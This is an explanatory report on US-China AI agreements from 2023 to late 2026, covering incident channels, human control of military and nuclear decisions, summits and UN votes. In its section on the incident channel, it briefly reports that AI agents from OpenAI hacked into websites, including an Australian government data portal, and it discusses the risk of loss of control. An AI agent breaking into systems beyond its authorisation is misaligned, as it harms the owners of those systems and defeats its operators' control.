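# US-China agreements on AI: rules for the competition and limits on it

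## Two kinds of agreement: rules of conduct and limits on capability

The United States and China have talked about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023 and have agreed on a few narrow points. Both governments also say they mean to lead in the technology. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race" and sets "global dominance" as the goal (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). China's president, Xi Jinping, has told his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025).

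When President Donald Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither agreed to slow AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the meeting that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control", which concerns who is in charge of the systems and does not limit how powerful they may become.

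The US and China could agree on rules of conduct for AI even while they try to outdo each other in it, because such rules cover how the two governments behave as they compete and leave each free to decide what to build.

### Conduct and capability

A rule of conduct is an agreement on how rivals behave while they compete. It can require a warning, forbid an act or reserve a decision for a human, and it leaves both sides free to build more capable systems. A capability limit is an agreement to slow, cap or halt the development of such systems.

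Road traffic has both rules of conduct and limits on capability. The requirement to signal before a turn governs how people drive but does not stop them from buying faster cars. A speed limiter in the engine caps how fast the car can go, however well its owner drives.

A recent example of a military rule of conduct is the understanding that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described to CNBC after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Under such a rule, either army may field better AI every year,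 provided that a person makes the decision to attack. A limit on military capability would be a cap on the number of missile launchers each country may own or, for AI, a ceiling on the computing power each may use to train targeting systems. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any such ceiling.

The same distinction applies to civilian AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the governments would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That is a rule of conduct because it deals with who gets hold of a model, not how capable the model is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November post in which US Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and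 to ban artificial superintelligence. She was asking for domestic law, which would become a capability limit between the two countries only if China took on the same duty.

Some rules of conduct are harder for governments to accept than others. Rules on warnings and human control are among the easiest. A promise never to use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in the other side's software would be harder, because each government would give up a tool it wants, even though the promise wouldn't limit AI development. Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, doubts that either government would give up such uses, because much of what makes advanced AI dangerous in hostile hands also has military or intelligence value.

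Mandatory testing before release can be a rule of conduct, a limit on capability, or something in between, depending on what a failed test obliges the developer to do. It usually applies to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Bessent said in early November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An agreement to exchange methods is clearly a rule of conduct. The governments could go further and each require its companies to test every frontier model. If a company only has to run the test and report the result, the requirement is still a rule of conduct. If a failed test bars the model from sale, the company loses revenue and time but may still use the model in-house and train the next one, so the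 rule restrains the spread of capable systems much more than their development. If a failed test means that training must stop until the company has fixed the fault, the agreement limits capability.

The newest announcement could also refer to either kind of agreement. On his return from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

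### What binds a government

Agreements also differ in form, and the form decides what a government risks by breaking its word.

A treaty binds a state under international law. If one party commits a serious breach, the other has legal grounds to suspend its own duties. Ratification is slow. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A treaty normally outlasts the leaders who made it, although a government can withdraw. The two countries have no treaty on AI.

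A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. Governments have reason to keep it because breaking it openly would embarrass them and the other side would probably then drop its half of the bargain. A new president can abandon it without a vote.

Governments can also issue parallel national statements, in which each publishes its own account of what they agreed, as the United States and China did in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) includes both versions. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use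 it. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence". These differences are small, and the substance matches. But each government is responsible only for its own wording, and neither passage defines an incident, so the statements could not settle a later dispute over whether one side owed the other a warning.

The November understanding on military decisions is even less well documented. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and its public basis is Bessent's account on television. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reports that Xi said at the same meeting that AI must always remain under human control. That statement is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

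The last arrangement is a working channel, a standing contact between named officials. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would lead the new dialogue within the existing framework for trade talks and had already held a first session. A channel doesn't oblige either side to respond, and it lasts only while officials on both sides find it useful. Its value depends on regular use, because officials who have talked in calm months are easier to believe in a crisis.

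In September the two governments agreed on an AI incident channel, a line for communicating about serious AI incidents, which is meant to become a contact of this sort. The channel is also a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which include hotlines and advance notice, make each side less likely to misread the other but do not reduce either side's forces. They are all rules of conduct. A ban on a particular kind of attack is also a rule of conduct, but it goes further because it takes away an option.

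The case for the channel rests partly on the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. This worry has grown with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. The US company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, asks what would happen if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A telephone line helps only if the government receiving the call believes the caller.

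Rules of conduct and limits on capability differ in what they require for verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. If a rule requires governments to warn each other of incidents, a government can tell whether it received a warning once an incident has come to light. To know whether a rival respects a cap on training, it would need some view of what happens inside the rival's data centres.

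Unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and other experts, which diplomats call Track II, often prepare official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to prepare the first meeting between the two governments on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Track II participants can try out proposals that no official could yet make, and anything they agree on is not binding.

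### Why these two countries

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". Their lead is easiest to see in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is the common unit for measuring compute.

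National shares depend on whether one counts chips or their computing power. Epoch AI has used customs and production records to estimate where new chips went. According to its figures, as reported in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the United States received about 72% of the computing power newly supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026 alone. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

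Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud firms. That 5% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Going by the figures for new supply, an agreement between the two governments would cover about four-fifths of the computing power added since 2022, most of it American.

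The US government tries to keep the gap wide through export controls, which legally restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which is not the company's most advanced. The US Commerce Department had also just acted against the renting of chips abroad.

The gap between the two countries' models is far smaller, and the evidence on it is poorer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a trading-news site, reports two estimates. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at about six and a half months. Stanford found a difference of 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Those votes reflect everyday use. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs*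 essay reposted by QOSHE, says the difference between the best American and Chinese models was "already marginal" in January for drafting text or routine code, but gives American models a clear advantage in reasoning and in using software tools. The estimate in months is therefore probably the better guide to the gap at the frontier, though it is second-hand.

Some of the catching up happens through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's leading model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model acquires some of the leading model's abilities, and the developer avoids part of the work of discovering how to build them. Arbel and Tokson cite a complaint by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.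 Followers also catch up in other ways. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. On Arbel and Tokson's reading, competitors had learned what they most needed to know from the release itself, which showed that the approach worked.

A fixed ceiling on compute that was the same for both countries would stop American companies first, because they have most of the compute. If the estimates of the gap between the two countries' models are right, both countries would reach a ceiling on what models can do within months of each other.

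### Four positions

Supporters of narrow rules want the two governments to start with a few dangers they clearly share and build from there. One of them, a Chinese scholar in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Supporters of capability limits answer that good conduct won't protect anyone if the systems themselves are dangerous, and they want both countries to slow or stop the development of more capable ones. Others favor talks but see no use for a binding agreement. They can cite Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, who says in The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Beijing's official position, according to a foreign ministry spokesman in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, is that it welcomes dialogue with Washington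 on terms of respect and reciprocity and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

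## What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other since 2023

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two governments' first agreement on AI was to discuss it. In November 2023, Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, a town near San Francisco. They affirmed that government experts from both countries needed to meet about the risks of advanced AI, but promised nothing more. AI was not their main business. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, the White House was happiest with two other results: a Chinese commitment to curb trade in the ingredients of the opioid fentanyl, and the resumption of some talks between the two militaries. Both governments also wanted to reset relations and communicate more reliably, and talking about AI served that aim and required little of either side.

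US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese delegation included officials from the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, a director-general at the Foreign Ministry, co-chaired the talks, as Zhang (2024) reported in the state-run China Daily.

The two governments issued no joint text after the talks and described them differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" discussion of each country's approach to AI safety and risk management. Diplomats use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed openly. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes the talks as "in-depth, professional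 and constructive" and lists global governance and AI's social and economic uses among the subjects. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

No second round followed. Brookings says the Geneva meeting stalled and blames the makeup of the delegations. It advises both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time. The complaints probably mattered too. If Beijing saw American restrictions as the main problem, it had little reason to return to discuss safety methods alone.

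Biden and Xi nevertheless reached their most specific agreement on AI six months later. In November 2024 they met in Lima, Peru, alongside the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI. Each government included the nuclear commitment in its own published account of the meeting.

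Before the Lima statement, Washington had already adopted this rule for its own forces and publicly urged China to do the same. Beijing gave up little by agreeing, since China had never claimed a right to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The statement is a political commitment to a rule of conduct, and it allows AI systems that detect missiles or advise commanders. The presidents created no body to work out the details, and Biden left office two months later.

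### A year without official AI talks

The US and Chinese governments held no meeting on AI in the first year of Trump's second term. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years after their Geneva meeting. Tsinghua posted the essay in Chinese under the title *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026).

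The governments were still talking, but about trade. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. On 5 December, Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, to go over what the presidents had settled. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) describes an exchange on economic matters and does not mention AI. He Lifeng and Bessent opened the AI dialogue nine months later. No pair of officials responsible for AI had a comparable working relationship or regular timetable, which may be why the two of them took on the subject.

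Talks continued outside government. The National Committee on US-China Relations (2025), a non-profit organisation in New York, published a consensus document from a dialogue on the digital economy held that October. The American and Chinese delegations agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the last day of the dialogue.

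### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). By then both governments had a more pressing reason to discuss AI. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, which worried many people in Washington and other capitals. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both sides feared the use of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Neither side had to blame the other for that shared danger.

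Bessent announced the result on CNBC during the summit. He said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and draw up a protocol on best practice to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Greek news site insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ* reported that the two countries had signed such a protocol, but the remarks it quotes from Bessent are in the future tense. China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, when a reporter asked about it at a Foreign Ministry briefing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

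Similar gaps appeared throughout the summit. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity". In her view, the Americans wanted deals to show at home, the Chinese wanted to establish a doctrine for the relationship, and both could claim stability without meaning the same thing by it.

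The two sides also gave different reasons for the talks. Bessent said that Washington could have a productive discussion because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be the same if China had a large lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each explanation presented the talks as a sign of that side's strength, which probably made them easier to defend at home.

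Planning for AI talks between the US and China took the whole summer. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of 21 July that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. Asia Times expected frontier models and intellectual property to lead the agenda. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' argument that Washington would also learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities from the talks. Beijing could hope to learn the same about the United States.

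### New York: the dialogue joins the trade talks

He Lifeng and Bessent met on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Greer and China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, also took part. The talks lasted around eight hours and covered trade, investment and AI.

"The US has proposed that we have a notification mechanism between the two countries," Bessent told reporters, as quoted in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Each government would use it to tell the other about national security incidents. Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on common goals and threats, and said the world's two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them. Greer said US export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion.

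China's position is less well documented because its officials described the talks mainly as a trade negotiation. The Commerce Ministry called them the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. At a ministry briefing reported in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, spokesman He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. In 2024, Chinese state television had called the Geneva talks the first meeting of an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The two descriptions are compatible if the ministry was counting only meetings within the trade mechanism. They also show that the new dialogue, led by different officials, did not continue the Geneva talks.

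The Geneva meeting had a Foreign Ministry director-general as its Chinese co-chair, while the new dialogue has a vice premier, who has far more authority to make commitments. He Lifeng and Bessent also meet often. But both are in charge of economic policy, and neither the Treasury nor the Chinese trade team is an obvious place to find experts on how AI systems fail. Brookings had warned in July about a shortage of such expertise. The arrangement also ties AI to a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 November. Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments extended it by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI meetings could end along with the two men's other negotiations.

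Although the two governments distrust each other's motives, neither came to New York prepared to slow AI development. Bessent had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed calls by American technology executives to pace development as "fear-mongering". The two sides could hope to agree only on incidents, misuse and testing.

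### The Washington summit and its two texts

Before Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI where it was. At their meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

The governments then published separate lists of results, and their lines on AI are almost the same. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its AI passage in full. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

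| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
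| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name |

Officials must have negotiated this wording together, because whole phrases match. It commits the governments to an exchange of views and a channel, but not to reaching conclusions in the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

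The most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he has ordered US documents to use "super intelligence". On 20 September Bessent was still calling the new body "the US-China AI dialogue", as quoted in Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Five days later the White House used the new name and said both leaders had agreed to it. China's list doesn't mention that agreement, and Chinese officials have continued to write "AI". The Chinese text and the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" both show that the channel also covers existing AI. The American text could mislead some readers on this point, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, which may not exist yet.

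The difference between the two sides' dates could matter more. The Chinese text places the next session in November, and Global Times reported that the Commerce Ministry put it "before the end of November". The American wording, "by November", is looser, and the Korea Times took it to refer to the meeting that Trump and Xi were expected to hold at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. If that is right, the presidents' meeting could satisfy the American deadline without another session between He Lifeng and Bessent.

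The least important difference between the two texts is the choice of verb. The White House wrote as if the dialogue already existed, while China wrote that the two sides agreed to create it. But both texts refer to the "next" exchange and so treat the New York meeting as the first.

AI was the seventh of the eight points on China's list. Below them, the Chinese text says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That passage does not mention AI, but the memorandum could matter if an AI system malfunctioned during a military encounter, because naval or air commanders would have to deal with it first and would need their own line to the other side.

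In May the White House described the relationship as one of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Respect is one of Beijing's standing conditions for dialogue with Washington, so the Americans had apparently accepted a Chinese word, though the Chinese had not accepted the term "super intelligence".

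### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which was behind the unofficial talks of October 2025. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to share testing methods, as well as practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

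The AI incident channel was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the summit that approved it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the countries were still setting it up.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. At the meeting, the two presidents were warm towards each other and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could eventually include AI, but neither government has announced its contents.

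China published its account the same day. In its one sentence on AI, which Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) summarised, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and ensure that AI is always under human control. The sentence is an appeal from Xi and does not record a joint decision. The account that Reuters and Global Times reported does not mention the use of AI in military operations. The American government had not released its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

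A day later, Bessent claimed that there was a military understanding. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for the Epoch Times, quotes him telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke only of major military operations. A rule for any military decision would be far broader than one for major operations, and no written text shows which Trump and Xi meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

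The presidents probably did discuss the subject. Bessent was in the room, and nine days earlier he had named human judgment as a topic for the dialogue. Xi's sentence about human control, which Rediff (2026) printed next to Bessent's account, is consistent with it. But while both governments published the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, Beijing could disown Bessent's account of Shenzhen without contradicting anything it has put in writing.

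Trump's remarks after Shenzhen were broader and vaguer. Besides promising "joint guardrails" on his return, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters at the White House that "whoever wins SI wins". VOA reported that during the APEC summit he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. These statements are consistent if he wants light rules, agreed with Xi alone, that leave American companies free to keep their lead. He has not said what those rules would be.

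*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet udn, said the two sides had confirmed that the next session of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, and that their teams had already discussed the agenda and who would attend in several rounds, online and in person. No other outlet appears to have published the date, and there are no known news reports that the meeting took place. This does not prove that the governments cancelled it, because Chinese ministries may have mentioned it in briefings that the foreign press did not cover. If they did not meet, the session promised for November in the Chinese text was late, unless the governments count the presidents' talks in Shenzhen. A fourth Trump-Xi meeting was expected at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

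### What the unofficial talks contributed

Track II talks continued through the years when officials did not meet about AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side. The two institutions have also released an interim report, and each has published three studies of AI terminology. It is hard to establish how much of this work reached the official talks. The most direct claim comes from Tech Policy Press, which says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped to prepare the Geneva meeting. The evidence for a link is weaker for 2026. Xiao Qian warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, as aisafetychina reported, and the channel agreed in September responds to that kind of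 danger. But Bessent presented the channel as an American proposal, and the press reports from New York don't connect it with any unofficial group. Track II participants may well have made the idea familiar in both capitals before officials took it up. The two governments still use different names for the technology they are discussing, so the work on terminology has had less visible effect.

### Agreed, discussed and refused

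The table sorts the issues by how far the two governments had got by late November 2026. "Agreed" means both have publicly confirmed the point.

| Issue | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting, November 2024 |
| A government dialogue on AI | Agreed | Promised at Woodside in 2023 and again in Beijing in May 2026; both texts of September 2026 |
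| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed, with no sign yet that it is working | Both texts of September 2026 |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed, according to Washington only | Bessent's interview of 20 November 2026; Xi spoke of human control in general |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Discussed | Bessent announced a protocol in May 2026; the September texts do not mention one |
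| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Proposed for discussion | Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026 |
| "Joint guardrails" or "moderate regulations" | Discussed, according to Trump | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen; no published content |
| A common name for the technology | Disputed | The White House reported an agreement; Chinese texts still use "AI" |
| US export controls on chips | Left out of the AI talks | Greer's statement in New York, September 2026 |
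| Slowing the development of frontier models | Refused by both | Trump's statement before the September summit; the Chinese Foreign Ministry's "fear-mongering" remark |

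## What the two governments have endorsed and refused in multilateral forums

The United States and China have taken positions on AI at international summits, in the UN General Assembly and in negotiations on autonomous weapons. Until the end of 2024, they often supported the same texts. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has refused several that it would probably have backed before. China has supported most UN texts on AI but has been reluctant to support those about weapons. None of the texts would have capped the development of more capable AI models, so their disagreements have been over general principles and rules of conduct.

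### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies. On the second day, a smaller group made up of the United States and its partners, but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

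The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two government texts. The United States joined nine other countries and the EU in issuing a leaders' declaration, but China was absent. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards thresholds for severe risk. A threshold marks the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Of all the summit texts, the ministers' statement came closest to a capability limit, though it left each government free to decide what to do when a model crossed a threshold.

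The two governments switched positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China was among about 60 countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement was too vague on global governance and did not cover national security adequately.

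The United States and China were among the nearly 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments are voluntary. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing the declaration was consistent with that position because it gave no international body any authority over American companies.

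### Military AI: three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, reports that support from the United States and China shrank with each summit. Both endorsed the "Call to Action" at The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. Neither endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

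Other countries were also less willing to sign. More than 50 had endorsed the first text and more than 60 the second. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 and includes three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

The declaration is mild. The principles listed in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, some of the 20 in the text, would not require an army to give up any weapons. They are human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and the sharing of information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

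Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That may explain why some allies hesitated, but not why China refused. Beijing had said little more in 2024, when its foreign ministry answered questions about Seoul by pointing to China's own proposals for governing AI and promising to stay open and constructive.

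China refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul, but two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower version of its call for human control over nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's broader scope may have contributed to the refusal. It covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would include the warning systems and advisory software that the Lima statement omits.

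The United States had also written its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched at The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, to test them throughout their service life and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Each state judges its own compliance. The first version included human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped from the revision. China had little reason to endorse American rules, even ones it might have accepted from another author.

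### Civilian AI at the United Nations

In 2024 the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly. In March the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capabilities, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions were adopted without a vote and excluded military uses. The Chinese resolution also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing can cite against US export controls. Washington could accept this wording because the resolution was not binding.

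The Assembly agreed in August 2025, again without a vote, to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to summarise research on the risks and benefits of AI, and it cannot set rules. Governments are due to exchange views at the Dialogue, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027.

The United States did not block this resolution, but it turned against the panel within months. When the Assembly voted on the 40 members in February 2026, 117 states, including China, approved them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, even though two of the 40 experts were American. Since the panel has no power over any government or company, the United States must have been objecting to the UN's role and to what the panel might lead to.

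The two governments repeated these positions in the Security Council in September 2026. The American representative opposed managing AI globally and transferring responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused "certain major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

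A Russian proposal in November 2026 split the UN further. It would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and call for wider access to the technology and for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. In 2024, every member state had accepted two texts on much the same subjects.

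### UN votes on military AI and nuclear command

Two votes on nearly the same text show the American reversal most clearly. In November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The resolution encouraged states to look at the opportunities and risks and to share good practice. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists North Korea and Russia as the two votes against.

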